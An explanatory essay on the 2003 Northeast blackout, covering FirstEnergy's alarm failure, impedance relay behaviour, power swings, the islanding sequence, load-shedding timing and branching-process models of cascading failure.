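AEP's first two calls were harder to interpret than they may seem. The Star-South Canton line had reconnected automatically at 14:27, before AEP telephoned, so an operator who checked the screen would have found its breakers in their normal positions and the line in service. The calls were evidence of a fault in FirstEnergy's alarms, because AEP had received an alarm for the event and FirstEnergy, at the other end of the same line, had not. The operators instead took the missing alarm as evidence against AEP's report.

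AEP had doubts as well. At 15:20, a minute after its second call, it decided to treat the substation's recordings as a "fluke" and look for another explanation.

When MISO called FirstEnergy at 15:36 about what would happen if a line failed, that line had already failed. FirstEnergy later maintained that the call led it to discover the loss of Harding-Chamberlin, but the investigators found nothing in the logs or recordings to show that anyone at FirstEnergy knew of that failure until after the blackout. The tree crew had seen the Hanna-Juniper fault but named the wrong line, and their report didn't match what the operator saw on his screen.

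In September 2003, a committee of the US House of Representatives released 650 pages of MISO's telephone transcripts, which show how little FirstEnergy could explain to callers. CBS News reported that when MISO asked what was happening, a FirstEnergy engineer answered, "We have no clue." The Southeast Missourian's *Federal hearings show confusion before blackout* quotes another exchange, in which Don Hunter of MISO complained that he had called ten minutes earlier and thought FirstEnergy was working on the problem. A man named Snickey at FirstEnergy replied that they were trying to, but "Our computer is not happy."

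The first recorded sign that anyone recognized the computers had failed came at 15:42, 88 minutes after the last alarm. FirstEnergy's western transmission operator told the computer staff that people were reporting line trips and nothing was updating. "I think we've got something seriously sick," he said. Elsewhere in its report, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force says it was the computer staff who called the operators about the alarms. The first account is more convincing because the operator's words were recorded.

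At around 15:45 the shift supervisor told his manager that they seemed to be losing the system. FirstEnergy sent staff to substations to check the equipment, but it never declared an emergency or clearly told MISO and its neighbours what was wrong. The operators knew that the alarms had failed, but they still didn't know which lines were out. When PJM warned them about Sammis-Star at 15:56, fourteen minutes after they first realised the alarms had failed, they said "AEP must have lost some major stuff", still assuming that the cause was in a neighbouring system.

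Different ratings may have added to the confusion over the Sammis-Star line. FirstEnergy used an emergency limit of 1,310 MVA, while PJM, MISO and AEP used 1,076 MVA. At a load of 1,150 MVA, for example, PJM would have seen the line at 107% of its limit, and FirstEnergy would have seen it at 88%. The investigators could not establish when or why the ratings had diverged.

### Situation awareness and hindsight

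Situation awareness is an operator's grasp of what is going on. Researchers commonly divide it into three levels: noticing what has changed, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. FirstEnergy's operators had trouble at each level. Without alarms, they did not notice the lines failing. When callers described the effects, the operators misunderstood them because they believed their own grid was sound. Without contingency analysis, they could not anticipate which failure would be dangerous next.

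*Naturalistic Decision Making For Power System Operators* describes a later attempt to follow these levels more closely, using transcripts of operators' conversations during simulated emergencies to assess their situation awareness. FirstEnergy's operators had never trained on a simulator. They learned on the job, and because the company had never experienced a major disturbance, they had little chance to practise recognising one.

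However, "situation awareness" can become a circular explanation, because saying that operators missed the failures because they lost it is close to repeating that they did not know about them. NERC also used the phrase, but it named five specific gaps behind it: FirstEnergy had no way to detect an alarm failure, no effective communication from its computer staff, no full test after a restart, no overview display and no regular contingency analysis. A company can correct each of these without measuring anyone's awareness.

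Hindsight makes the operators look worse than they probably were. A reader of the investigation sees the relevant calls in order and knows how the day ended, but the operators received them amid other work, on a hot afternoon when low voltages did not seem unusual. Some of the reports were vague, and the tree crew's was wrong. A FirstEnergy employee told investigators that alarms often updated slowly or died completely, and that their failure on 14 August did not surprise him.

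That last point excuses the operators more than the company. FirstEnergy knew that its alarms sometimes failed, yet it had installed nothing to detect a failure and did not require its computer staff to report one. It could have done both without foreseeing a race condition.

The timing of the calls also partly excuses the operators. Between the last alarm and 15:35, the main warnings about the lines were two calls from AEP, both about a line that was back in service. At least nine more warnings arrived between 15:35 and 15:46. The western operator reported the computer failure seven minutes after those warnings began. By then, FirstEnergy had lost all three of the 345-kV lines that hit trees.

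## The cascade, second by second

At 16:05:57 EDT, two seconds after the loss of the Dale-West Canton line, a protective relay disconnected Sammis-Star, the last 345-kV line bringing power into northern Ohio from the southeast. NERC's *Technical Analysis of the August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) puts the current on Sammis-Star at 2,850 amperes, which was 130% of FirstEnergy's emergency rating and about 158% of the lower rating that PJM, MISO and AEP used. No tree touched the line, and there was no short circuit.

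For the first three minutes of the cascade, lines failed one after another, and the grid settled after each loss. Power then began to swing between regions. After 90 seconds of these swings, the grid broke into pieces within nine seconds, and most of the pieces lost power over the next minute or so.

Investigators had to reconstruct these events from thousands of records, some with conflicting time stamps. Their computer model advanced a quarter of a cycle at a time, or 240 steps for each second of the cascade. According to Electricity Forum's *In Big Blackout, Hindsight Is Not 20/20*, Gerry Cauley, who helped direct the industry's investigation, said plotting two or three seconds of the cascade took weeks. The model had reached 16:10:40 when the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force published its final report in April 2004, and 16:11:00 when NERC published in July. Explanations of later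 events are the investigators' best hypotheses.

### Why a loaded line looked like a short circuit

Sammis-Star had an impedance relay, the most common type on transmission lines. It measures the voltage *V* and the current *I* at one end of the line and divides them:

Z = V / I

The relay divides voltage by current to get the apparent impedance, Z, in ohms. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so Z drops. Z is lower when the fault is nearer, so the relay can use it to estimate the distance to the fault.

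Each relay has three settings, called zones. Zone 1 covers the nearest 80% of the line and acts without delay. Zone 2 covers the whole line and a little beyond, and acts after a short delay. Zone 3 reaches well past the far end and acts after one or two seconds, as a backup in case equipment closer to the fault fails to disconnect it. Engineers had set zone 3 on the Sammis-Star line to detect faults on the far side of a transformer at the Star substation. A relay must respond to fairly high impedances to detect faults that far away, and a very heavily loaded line can produce an impedance in the same range.

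The voltages and currents below are illustrative values for a 345-kV line, on which the voltage between each wire and the ground is normally about 200 kV. The two relay settings are real ones from Consumers Power, which maintained several 345-kV lines in Michigan. It had relays set to 88 ohms on 14 August and reduced the setting to 55 ohms after the blackout.

| Condition | Voltage | Current | Z | Relay set to 88 ohms | Relay set to 55 ohms |
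|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary load | 200 kV | 1,000 A | 200 ohms | No trip | No trip |
| Overload at low voltage | 180 kV | 2,800 A | 64 ohms | Trip | No trip |
| Distant short circuit | 100 kV | 1,600 A | 63 ohms | Trip | No trip |
| Nearby short circuit | 60 kV | 3,000 A | 20 ohms | Trip | Trip |

When set to 88 ohms, the relay disconnects the overloaded line just as it would for a distant short circuit. Lowering the setting to 55 ohms keeps the line in service, but the relay no longer responds to the distant short circuit, so the company loses some backup protection.

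Low voltage reduces a line's apparent impedance (Z), which is voltage divided by current, in two ways. The voltage itself is lower, and the line has to carry more current to deliver the same power, so Z falls with the square of the voltage. At 80% of normal voltage, Z is 64% of its normal value (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64).

Real relays also measure the timing of the current relative to the voltage. The current lags well behind the voltage during a short circuit, and a large flow of reactive power produces a similar lag. The reactive flow on Sammis-Star was almost ten times what it had been earlier in the day, so the line's load looked even more like a fault.

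### One line at a time, 16:05:57 to 16:09:06

After Sammis-Star tripped, power could still reach northern Ohio from Pennsylvania along the southern shore of Lake Erie, from southwestern Ohio, and from Michigan and Ontario. Almost immediately, Michigan went from importing about 150 MW from FirstEnergy to exporting 200 MW to it, and another 100 MW moved from PJM through New York into Ontario. Recorders at Niagara Falls picked up a small oscillation that quickly died away.

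More 138-kV lines failed in Ohio over the next three minutes, but the flow between Michigan and FirstEnergy held steady. The grid had time to settle between failures, though NERC compared this stage to falling dominoes.

At 16:08:59 the 345-kV line through Muskingum, Ohio Central and Galion began to trip. It had at least one real short circuit to ground, reconnected twice, and tripped on a zone 3 relay before it failed for good. Seven seconds later a zone 3 relay disconnected the line from East Lima to Fostoria Central, where the voltage had fallen to 80% of normal. These two lines had carried power from southern and western Ohio to the cities along Lake Erie.

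### Power swings, 16:09:06 to 16:10:36

The loss of East Lima-Fostoria Central had a much larger effect. The flow from Michigan into northern Ohio jumped from 200 MW to 2,300 MW. Michigan had been sending power to Ontario, but now 500 to 700 MW flowed the other way. New York drew about 700 MW from PJM to supply this flow. Power at Niagara Falls oscillated for more than ten seconds, and the swings grew for several cycles before they began to shrink.

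The swings arose because generators are heavy rotating machines. Power flows between two of them when one rotor is slightly ahead of the other, and the flow depends on the angle between them. Schäfer, Witthaut and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamically induced cascading failures in supply networks*, use a standard simplified formula for this:

F = K × sin(θ₂ − θ₁)

F is the flow, θ₁ and θ₂ are the rotor angles, and K is the most the connection can carry. If a line fails, K drops, and the angle between the rotors has to grow to deliver the same power. The rotors overshoot the new angle and swing back, like a weight on a spring.

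Suppose a connection with K = 1,000 MW carries 600 MW, which requires an angle of about 37°. A line then fails, reducing K to 700 MW and raising the required angle to about 59°. Without friction or other damping, the rotors would first swing to about 88°, and at that moment the connection would carry almost 700 MW. A relay that acts without delay at 650 MW would disconnect it, even though a calculation based only on the steady load of 600 MW would show no problem.

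Beyond 90°, a wider angle between the generators reduces the power flowing between them, so less force pulls them back together. If they move too far apart, they cannot return, which is called loss of synchronism.

Schäfer and colleagues demonstrated the effect of such swings in a simulated grid with two producers, three consumers and seven lines. After they removed one line, a steady-state calculation showed every remaining line within its limit. In the full simulation, however, a swing overloaded another line about a second later, and the failures eventually disconnected the entire grid. Their model trips a line the instant it exceeds its limit, whereas a normal zone 3 relay waits a second or two. On a real grid, a very brief swing is most likely to trip lines whose relays have no delay.

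On 14 August the grid held together for 90 seconds after the East Lima-Fostoria Central line failed. Power plants in Ohio and Michigan lost 946 MW of output during this time, including 300 MW at a large plant in central Michigan. More power had to come into Michigan from Indiana, and voltages fell further.

### Nine seconds, 16:10:36 to 16:10:45

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:10:36.2 | A line from Argenta to Battle Creek in southern Michigan trips, followed by two more within 0.6 seconds |
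| 16:10:38.4 | Detroit loses its last 345-kV connection to western Michigan |
| 16:10:38.6 | Cleveland loses its last 345-kV connection to Pennsylvania |
| 16:10:39 | The flow from Ontario into Michigan peaks at 3,700 MW |
| 16:10:39.5 to 16:10:40.0 | Cleveland and Toledo separate from Detroit |
| 16:10:40 | The flow has reversed, with 2,100 MW moving from Michigan into Ontario |
| 16:10:41.9 | Cleveland separates from Toledo |
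| 16:10:45.2 | The last major line between New Jersey and New York trips |

In the investigators' simulations, the Michigan lines were not overloaded just before they tripped, so low voltage and the shifting angle between the two halves of the state are more likely explanations than excess load alone. Several of the lines had zone 2 relays set to act like zone 3 relays but with no deliberate delay. The Argenta-Battle Creek line reconnected automatically after less than a second, but by then the grids at its two ends were 70° apart, and it tripped again.

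Detroit, Toledo and Cleveland still needed power, and the only major route left ran through Ontario. Power that had been crossing Ohio and Michigan from the south and west now flowed around Lake Erie through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario, and entered Michigan from the east. The flow from Ontario into Michigan, which had been between 250 and 350 MW since the earlier swing, rose more than tenfold in less than a second.

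The surge reversed when Cleveland and Toledo separated from Detroit. NERC attributes the reversal to a natural swing back, strengthened by the sudden loss of so much demand. The flow across the border changed by 5,800 MW in about a second.

The low voltage had limited how much power Detroit's generators could deliver, while their turbines kept driving them at full output, so the rotors sped up. Once Detroit no longer had to supply Cleveland and Toledo, its voltage recovered, but the generators could not slow down in time to stay synchronized. Several large power stations shut down, including Belle River and the Fermi nuclear plant. The frequency in Detroit rose to almost 61.7 hertz and then began to fall at 2 hertz per second.

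The surge also split New York from Pennsylvania. At 16:10:39, zone 1 relays, which act without delay, disconnected two lines between the two states that were 285 and 333 kilometres long. Zone 1 covers a fixed share of a line, so it spans a larger range of impedances on a longer line, and a power swing is more likely to fall within it. Three lower-voltage lines disconnected at 16:10:44.

This left New Jersey as the only strong link between the Northeast and the rest of the Eastern Interconnection. The 500-kV line from Branchburg, New Jersey, to Ramapo, New York, tripped at 16:10:45 while carrying more than 3,000 MVA at 79% of normal voltage. At the same time, Ontario lost its lines to the northwest, along Lake Superior. No operator ordered any of these separations.

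### The islands

The Northeast had been importing power, and the break cut it off from about 3,700 MW of generation meant for it. Within seconds the region began to split into smaller islands, which fared very differently.

| Area | Condition after separating | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Most of New England and the Canadian Maritime provinces | Had been exporting almost 600 MW to New York | Stayed powered |
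| Western New York | Kept large hydroelectric plants on both sides of the Canadian border | Stabilised with about half its earlier load |
| Eastern New York, including New York City | Short of generation; frequency quickly fell below 58 hertz | Blacked out, apart from the Albany area |
| Most of Ontario | Short of generation; still sending power to Michigan | Shut down at 16:11:58 |
| Cleveland | Short of generation even after load shedding | Blacked out |
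| Toledo | Separated from Cleveland | Rejoined the Eastern Interconnection; most customers regained power |

Ontario lost power in several steps. When it separated from western New York at 16:10:50, plants able to produce 2,300 MW stayed connected to the New York side. This left western New York with too much generation, and its frequency rose to 63.4 hertz. Ontario was short of generation, so its frequency fell and automatic equipment disconnected 3,000 MW of demand. Three lines to New York reconnected at 16:10:56, but Ontario was still so short of power that it had to shed another 4,800 MW within two seconds. The lines tripped again at 16:11:10. By 16:11:57 Ontario's frequency was down to 56 hertz, and it was still supplying 2,500 MW to Michigan and Ohio. Its last connections to Michigan failed at that point, and a second later Toronto, Hamilton and Ottawa lost power. The province lost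 22,500 MW of load in the shutdown.

Across the affected area, automatic equipment responded to low frequency by disconnecting about 25,600 MW of demand, roughly 41% of the 61,800 MW the blackout affected. The 25,600 MW total is the sum of regional figures from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force. In New York City and its surroundings, the utility Consolidated Edison shed more than 40% of its load this way, but the city still lost power.

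Load shedding fell short partly because supply kept shrinking and voltage and frequency were swinging violently. Customers draw less power at low voltage, so disconnecting them then relieved the grid less than planned. NERC considered it unlikely that eastern New York could have rebalanced supply and demand that quickly, though it might have if the separation had been slower and more generators had stayed on.

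The times at which generators shut down show how quickly the supply fell:

| Interval | Generating units lost | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16:05:57 to 16:10:38.6 | 29 | One every 10 seconds |
| 16:10:38.6 to 16:10:45.2 | 50 | About 8 per second |
| After 16:10:45.2 | 431 | About 3 per second until 16:13 |

Many generators shut down some time after the event that caused them to, so these figures probably understate how much of the damage the surge had already done. The disturbance first affected one large unit at 16:10:37, but the unit didn't shut down until 16:11:47.

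Some of these shutdowns may have been unnecessary. Some generators had relays set to disconnect them when the voltage fell to 90% of normal or higher, though the investigators thought 80% was the highest justifiable setting. Other generators had settings that did not fit the region's load-shedding plan, so they could shut down before disconnecting customers had time to help. It remains uncertain how common unnecessary shutdowns were, because the investigators had no useful information about why 40% of the generators went offline.

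### What the zone 3 relays added

Sammis-Star was the first of many lines to trip in this way. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that zone 3 relays, or zone 2 relays set to act like them, disconnected another thirteen important lines between 16:06:01 and 16:10:38.6. All the relays worked as they were set to. The investigators concluded that the relays greatly widened the blackout and sped it up, but did not cause it.

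There is good evidence that these relays sped up the cascade. The Dale-West Canton line had stayed in service for 23 minutes despite a severe overload. A zone 3 relay trips a line after only a second or two, and some of the Michigan relays acted with no delay. Without these relays, many of the overloaded lines could have stayed in service for minutes longer, although nobody can calculate exactly how long.

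Whether the relays caused the blackout depends on what counts as a cause. One of them began the cascade by disconnecting the Sammis-Star line. But NERC looked for causes in the decisions that had left the line so overloaded, and on that view the relay only determined when the line failed. The count of thirteen includes the Muskingum line, even though that line had a real short circuit as well as a zone 3 trip.

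Many regions in the United States and Canada had already stopped using zone 3 relays for backup protection on lines of 230 kV and above, because an extreme load could make the relays trip a line that had no fault.

### Why it stopped where it did

The surge weakened as it travelled. Far enough from Lake Erie, the changes in voltage and current were too small to trip lines. Denser, higher-voltage networks also absorbed more of the disturbance. AEP's 765-kV lines and PJM's 500-kV lines offered many alternative routes. The cascade instead went through western Ohio and Michigan, where fewer lines each had to take a larger share of the surge.

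Some areas also avoided the blackout because they separated early. Relays protected PJM by disconnecting its long lines to New York, although the same kind of relay action had spread the failure across Ohio and Michigan. The ties between Ontario and Michigan were only about three kilometres long and much harder to trip, so until a second before most of Ontario shut down, the province stayed connected to a region that badly needed power. Ontario might have failed anyway, since it had also lost the output of its hydroelectric plants near New York.

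Québec was protected by its main connections to its neighbours, which convert alternating current to direct current and back, so frequency swings do not readily pass through them. These links also kept supplying New York and New England, which helped the islands there stay powered.

Preparation probably helped as well. Operators in PJM, New York and New England had expected high demand that afternoon, so they had raised voltages and kept more reactive power in reserve. This gave their grids more room to absorb the swings, but not enough to prevent the blackout in New York City.

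Even in New England, operators had to step in after the automatic equipment had acted. Voltages rose after the separation, and relays disconnected capacitors to bring them down. Customers then began using more power again, and within about five minutes the voltages were too low. Operators had called on all their fast-starting generators by 16:16, and by 16:40 they had cut off about 505 MW of demand in Connecticut and western Massachusetts. Without these steps, parts of New England might have had a voltage collapse after the rest of the cascade was over.

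### Why the investigators reject "voltage collapse"

Some people described the whole blackout as a voltage collapse, a self-reinforcing loss of voltage and reactive power. The area around Cleveland and Akron had been at risk of one that afternoon.

Both official investigations concluded that voltage collapse did not cause the cascade. The Cleveland-Akron area had just enough reactive power to keep its voltage stable, though low, when its first lines hit trees. Later lines tripped because of overloads and relay settings, and after each loss the voltage settled at a lower level instead of continuing to fall. At Niagara Falls, voltage remained stable until about 16:10:30, despite large swings in power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force called the voltage instability that followed "a companion to, not a driver of" the loss of synchronism.

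The two investigations differ slightly on how low the voltage fell in Ohio, but both figures leave very little margin. NERC says the voltage at Star dropped below 90% of normal after Star-South Canton failed at about 15:42, while the Task Force's simulations put it at 90.8% just before the cascade.

The investigators' distinction is still useful because a self-reinforcing fall in voltage and a loss of synchronism are different failures. But low voltage contributed to this cascade from the start. It reduced the impedance that the relays measured, which helped cause them to disconnect lines that had no short circuit.

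## When the blackout could no longer be stopped

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force calls the trip of the Sammis-Star line at 16:05:57 the last point at which anyone could have averted the cascade. By then, northern Ohio had lost about 600 MW of demand, about 1% of the 61,800 MW that the blackout went on to affect.

When investigators published their interim findings in November 2003, US energy secretary Spencer Abraham called the blackout largely preventable. But he said that once the problem had grown to a certain size, "nothing could have been done", the Los Angeles Times reported. The evidence shows more precisely when it became too late, though the time differs for each way of responding.

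### How many customers it would have taken

The most promising remedy was to cut off some customers around Cleveland and Akron. The investigators found that changing the output of power plants would not have eliminated the overloads by itself. In their model, restoring either of two failed lines, Harding-Chamberlin or Hanna-Juniper, eased the overloads on the 138-kV network, and restoring both brought every 138-kV line back within its emergency rating. NERC thought that operators who knew about the loss of Harding-Chamberlin could have considered reconnecting it by hand. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force doubted that reconnecting either line would have worked, because both had already hit trees.

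For load shedding, the investigators modelled two moments, one just before the final loss of Star-South Canton and one just before the loss of Sammis-Star:

| Moment | Load cut off | Voltage at Star, % of nominal | Load on the line about to fail, % of emergency rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15:41 | None | 91.7 | 91 (Star-South Canton) |
| Before 15:41 | 500 MW | 95.6 | 87 |
| Before 15:41 | 1,000 MW | 96.6 | 81 |
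| Before 16:05:57 | None | 90.8 | 120 (Sammis-Star) |
| Before 16:05:57 | 1,500 MW | 95.9 | 101 |

The investigators found that shedding load before 15:41 would have prevented the later loss of Sammis-Star, which began the cascade. It might not have prevented the tree beneath Star-South Canton from tripping that line. The investigators' wording leaves some doubt about whether shedding 500 MW would have been enough to keep Sammis-Star in service or the full 1,000 MW would have been needed.

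By 16:05, the load to be cut was 1,500 MW. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that cutting this much before Sammis-Star tripped, by hand or automatically, could have averted the blackout. The cut would have raised the line's apparent impedance, the quantity its relay measured, by about a quarter (from 0.908 ÷ 1.20 to 0.959 ÷ 1.01). Sammis-Star would still have been at 101% of FirstEnergy's emergency rating, and at roughly 123% of the lower rating that its neighbours used, so the grid would not have been secure again and operators would have needed to find more relief soon afterwards.

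These amounts were large for the two cities but small compared with the blackout:

| Load cut off | Share of Cleveland-Akron demand at 15:05 (6,715 MW) | Share of the load the blackout affected (61,800 MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 MW | 7% | 0.8% |
| 1,500 MW | 22% | 2.4% |

If 500 MW was enough at 15:41, the amount required tripled in less than 25 minutes, rising by about 40 MW per minute on average. The investigators gave no figures for the time in between, but the amount probably rose in jumps, because a dozen 138-kV lines failed between 15:39 and 15:59, five of them at once.

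### Twenty-four minutes

FirstEnergy's western operator reported the computer failure at 15:42, 24 minutes before the cascade. This was the first sign that anyone in the control room recognised the trouble. It came within about a minute of the Star-South Canton line's final failure at 15:41:35, the latest point at which the investigators tested the smaller cuts. When the shift supervisor warned his manager at around 15:45, there were still about 20 minutes left to act.

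In that time FirstEnergy mostly tried to find out what was happening. It sent staff to the Star substation at 15:48 and began asking for staff in its regions at 15:50. Around then, AEP and PJM were discussing the situation as an emergency. They could see 138-kV lines tripping and others overloaded, but found no practical way to relieve the overloads across the boundaries between companies and coordinators.

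FirstEnergy was also poorly equipped to cut off customers quickly. Its emergency plan was mainly for energy shortages. The company would first call on customers who had agreed to reduce their use, then appeal to the public, then lower the voltage, and only then disconnect customers. It planned to rotate the cuts among groups of customers, which required calling out staff to operate switches. Operators could disconnect customers immediately through remotely controlled circuit breakers, but FirstEnergy had few of these. Its written procedures for overloads and low voltage included disconnecting customers, but its operators did not use them.

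The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force is not quite consistent about whether these 24 minutes were long enough. It says in one place that by 15:46 it may already have been too late for even a large cut to help, but concludes elsewhere that a cut of 1,500 MW at any time before 16:05:57 could have worked. The two statements are easier to reconcile if the first is about what people could still do and the second is about what the grid needed. A modeller can remove 1,500 MW from a simulation instantly, but FirstEnergy would have had to find enough switches and people to operate them. The investigators do not state this explanation, though, and they did not estimate how long a manual cut of that size would have taken.

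The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reported in April 2004 that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting a piece of its system in the Cleveland area. That fairly summarises the investigators' modelling. But if the company needed half an hour to disconnect that piece, it would have had to start by 15:36, six minutes before anyone in its control room is known to have realised that the alarms had failed.

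### Which responses were fast enough

The same subtraction works for any response. If a measure takes *T* minutes to work and the deadline is 16:05:57, someone has to start it at least *T* minutes before then.

| Response | Time to take effect | Latest start | Situation on 14 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission loading relief | Usually 30 to 60 minutes | Between 15:06 and 15:36 | AEP asked for it at 15:35 |
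| Manual cut of 1,500 MW with equipment designed for it | 10 minutes | 15:56 | FirstEnergy had no such capability |
| Automatic load shedding at low voltage | Several seconds | Seconds before 16:05:57, possibly later | Not installed in Cleveland or Akron |

AEP's request for transmission loading relief would have only just met the limit, even if PJM had issued the order immediately and it had taken effect in the shortest usual time. It would hardly have reduced the overload on Star-South Canton anyway, according to the investigators, who checked the effect of the 350 MW request with an industry program that was available that afternoon. Most of the power on that line was going to local customers. Some of it replaced the lost output of Eastlake 5, for which FirstEnergy was buying 342 MW from PJM and 126 MW from Ameren, a utility to the west.

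The ten-minute figure comes from an order NERC gave FirstEnergy in February 2004, after the blackout. It required the company to develop the ability to reduce load around Cleveland and Akron by 1,500 MW within ten minutes of an instruction from MISO or its own operator. After the 1965 blackout, the council that coordinates reliability in New York, New England and eastern Canada had already adopted manual load shedding within ten minutes.

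With that capability, FirstEnergy would have had about eleven minutes to decide, from the supervisor's warning at 15:45 until 15:56. An operator who waited for PJM's warning about Sammis-Star, which also came at 15:56, would have had almost no time to spare.

Automatic under-voltage load shedding disconnects customers without waiting for a telephone call. Relays in a city measure the voltage, and if it stays below a set level for several seconds, they disconnect a block of customers that engineers chose in advance. If the voltage keeps falling, they disconnect another block. The blocks usually add up to several hundred megawatts. Utilities in parts of the Northeast, Ontario and the West used such systems in 2003, but the systems were optional.

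Cleveland did have automatic load shedding that responded to low frequency. Between 16:10:39 and 16:10:50 it helped to cut off about 1,750 MW. This was more than the 1,500 MW that could have prevented the cascade, but it came almost five minutes after Sammis-Star tripped, and Cleveland blacked out anyway. The equipment was fast enough, but frequency was the wrong trigger for this emergency. It stayed close to normal while the lines into Cleveland were failing, and fell sharply only after the city had lost its main connections to the rest of the grid.

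### Was anything possible after 16:05:57?

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force appears to contradict itself about when the blackout could no longer be stopped. It states that the speed of the zone 2 and zone 3 relays "eliminated any possibility after 16:05:57" that operators or automatic equipment could have limited the cascade. But one page earlier, it says that under-voltage load shedding in northeast Ohio, had it existed, might have reduced or eliminated the overloads that spread the cascade by acting at or before 16:09:06, more than three minutes later, when the line from East Lima to Fostoria Central was lost.

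The first statement refers to the "limited operator tools available". NERC says more explicitly that the cascade would have been difficult or impossible to stop with "installed protection and controls". The equipment in place on 14 August could not have stopped the cascade after 16:05:57, but equipment that FirstEnergy had not installed might have. The two statements are compatible if the point of no return depends on how fast the responder acts.

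The state of the grid during those three minutes supports this reading. In the 189 seconds from 16:05:57 to 16:09:06, the grid settled again after each line failed. That was enough time for a device that waits several seconds before disconnecting a block of customers to act many times, but not enough for a control room that needed ten minutes. After 16:09:06 the large power swings between regions began, and at 16:10:38 the grid started to lose synchronism. Cutting load in Ohio was then much less likely to help.

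Whether an automatic system would really have acted in time depends on its trigger. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force gives a likely range of 89% to 92% of nominal voltage, or even higher. The investigators' simulated voltages at Star allow a rough comparison, although the relays would have measured the voltage at other places nearer the customers:

- With a trigger at 92%, the relays would have begun to act by about 15:41, when the voltage at Star was 91.7% and a cut of 500 MW might have been enough.
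- With a trigger at 89%, they would still have been waiting when Sammis-Star tripped, because the voltage at Star was 90.8%.

FirstEnergy accepted voltages as low as 90% in normal operation, so it would probably not have chosen to disconnect customers at 92%. For automatic load shedding to prevent the blackout, FirstEnergy would also have needed a stricter view of what counted as low voltage.

NERC was also cautious, listing the lack of under-voltage load shedding as a matter for further investigation, not as a cause of the blackout. Speed did not guarantee that other automatic measures would work either. The investigators simulated schemes that would detect an approaching cascade and split the grid at chosen boundaries, and concluded that these would have been ineffective on 14 August.

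Nearly all of the damage came after even the latest of these deadlines. When Cleveland lost its last 345-kV connection to Pennsylvania at 16:10:38.6, only 29 generating units, about 6% of the eventual total, had shut down since the cascade began.

### If the relays had waited

A slower cascade could also have left more time to stop the blackout. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force considered what might have happened if the zone 3 relays, and the zone 2 relays set to act like them, had not disconnected overloaded lines within seconds. Each line might then have carried its overload for as long as 20 to 30 minutes before heating enough to sag into something and short-circuit. The task force suggested that if this period had lasted between 15 minutes and an hour, people might have recognised the problem and cut off load in Ohio.

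The best evidence for the estimate is a single 138-kV line, Dale-West Canton, which lasted 23 minutes under a severe overload. How long any other line would last depends on the wind, the line's load and length, the tension in the wire and the clearance under every span, and the investigators said that even sophisticated modelling could not predict it. Some lines, such as the short-circuited one through Muskingum, would have failed early anyway.

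The relays clearly removed some time in which people could have acted, but it is much less certain that anyone would have used it to save the grid. FirstEnergy had not ordered any load shedding in the 24 minutes it already had, so another 15 might have changed little. But MISO's state estimator and contingency analysis had returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, so another 15 minutes would have given MISO its first real chance that afternoon to show FirstEnergy which lines were in danger. With another hour, even a company that had to send people out to operate switches could probably have disconnected a substantial amount of load.

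### Cutting off customers on uncertain evidence

An operator who cuts power to part of a city causes immediate and obvious harm. If this prevents a larger blackout, it may be hard to prove that the larger blackout would have happened. If the operator waits and the grid recovers, nobody loses power.

As a rough calculation, suppose that cutting off 1,500 MW of demand would certainly prevent a blackout of 61,800 MW, and that each megawatt lost does the same harm in either case. The cut is then worthwhile whenever the chance of the larger blackout is above 2.4% (1,500 ÷ 61,800). An operator who made the cut every time the risk was exactly 2.4% would do as much harm overall as one who never acted. But few operators could keep their jobs that way, because they would cut off customers unnecessarily about 40 times for every blackout prevented.

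The threshold also depends on whose losses the operator counts. An operator who counts only the 6,715 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron should wait until the risk of a blackout reaches 22% (1,500 ÷ 6,715). Most of the harm on 14 August fell on people outside FirstEnergy's territory, so the company had less reason to act early than the region as a whole. The real thresholds would differ because a deliberate cut can be much shorter than a blackout, which favours acting sooner, but may also fail to prevent one, which favours waiting.

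The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force recognised part of this problem. It warned that companies and individual operators might hesitate to shed load if they feared lawsuits or retaliation. It recommended that legislatures and regulators protect them from liability when they shed load under approved guidelines, and state publicly that doing so is not a sign of operator failure. Requiring approved guidelines matters because companies must then decide in advance what evidence justifies a cut. An operator then only has to judge whether the conditions in the guidelines exist, rather than weigh the interests of a whole region in a few minutes.

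A separate recommendation called for common definitions of normal, alert and emergency conditions. On 14 August the organisations involved did not agree on whether there was an emergency. Some regions already had an intermediate "alert" state, which lets operators respond to worrying signs before they are sure there is an emergency. An alert at 15:42 could have let FirstEnergy start preparing to disconnect customers while its operators were still working out which lines had failed.

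But fear of blame probably explains little of what happened that afternoon. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, operators at FirstEnergy, MISO, PJM and AEP did not call for emergency action because they did not know or understand enough about the state of the grid. Cleveland had also had load cuts in 1994, so shedding load there was not unthinkable. Legal protection would have been most useful between 15:45 and 15:56, when the supervisor believed they were losing the system and a ten-minute cut could still have worked, if FirstEnergy had been able to make one.

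## Why slow failures turn fast, and whether other blackouts did the same

FirstEnergy lost three 345-kV lines in 36 minutes and the fourth, Sammis-Star, 24 minutes later. Less than five minutes after that, most of the Northeast split from the rest of the Eastern Interconnection within nine seconds. Whether a series of failures grows or dies out depends on how many further failures each one causes, and how quickly it does so depends on how long each one takes to cause them.

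### How many failures each failure causes

The electrical engineer Ian Dobson and colleagues model blackouts as a branching process, which scientists also use to model family trees, epidemics and cosmic rays. In the version in *An estimator of propagation of cascading failure* (Dobson, Wierzbicki and colleagues, 2006), failures come in stages. Each failure independently causes a random number of failures in the next stage, with an average of λ (lambda).

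If λ is below 1, the expected total, counting the first failure, is:

1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1 / (1 − λ)

A shorter derivation gives the same expected total, *T*. The first failure causes λ others on average, and each of those starts its own cascade of expected size *T*, so *T* = 1 + λ*T*, which gives *T* = 1/(1 − λ).

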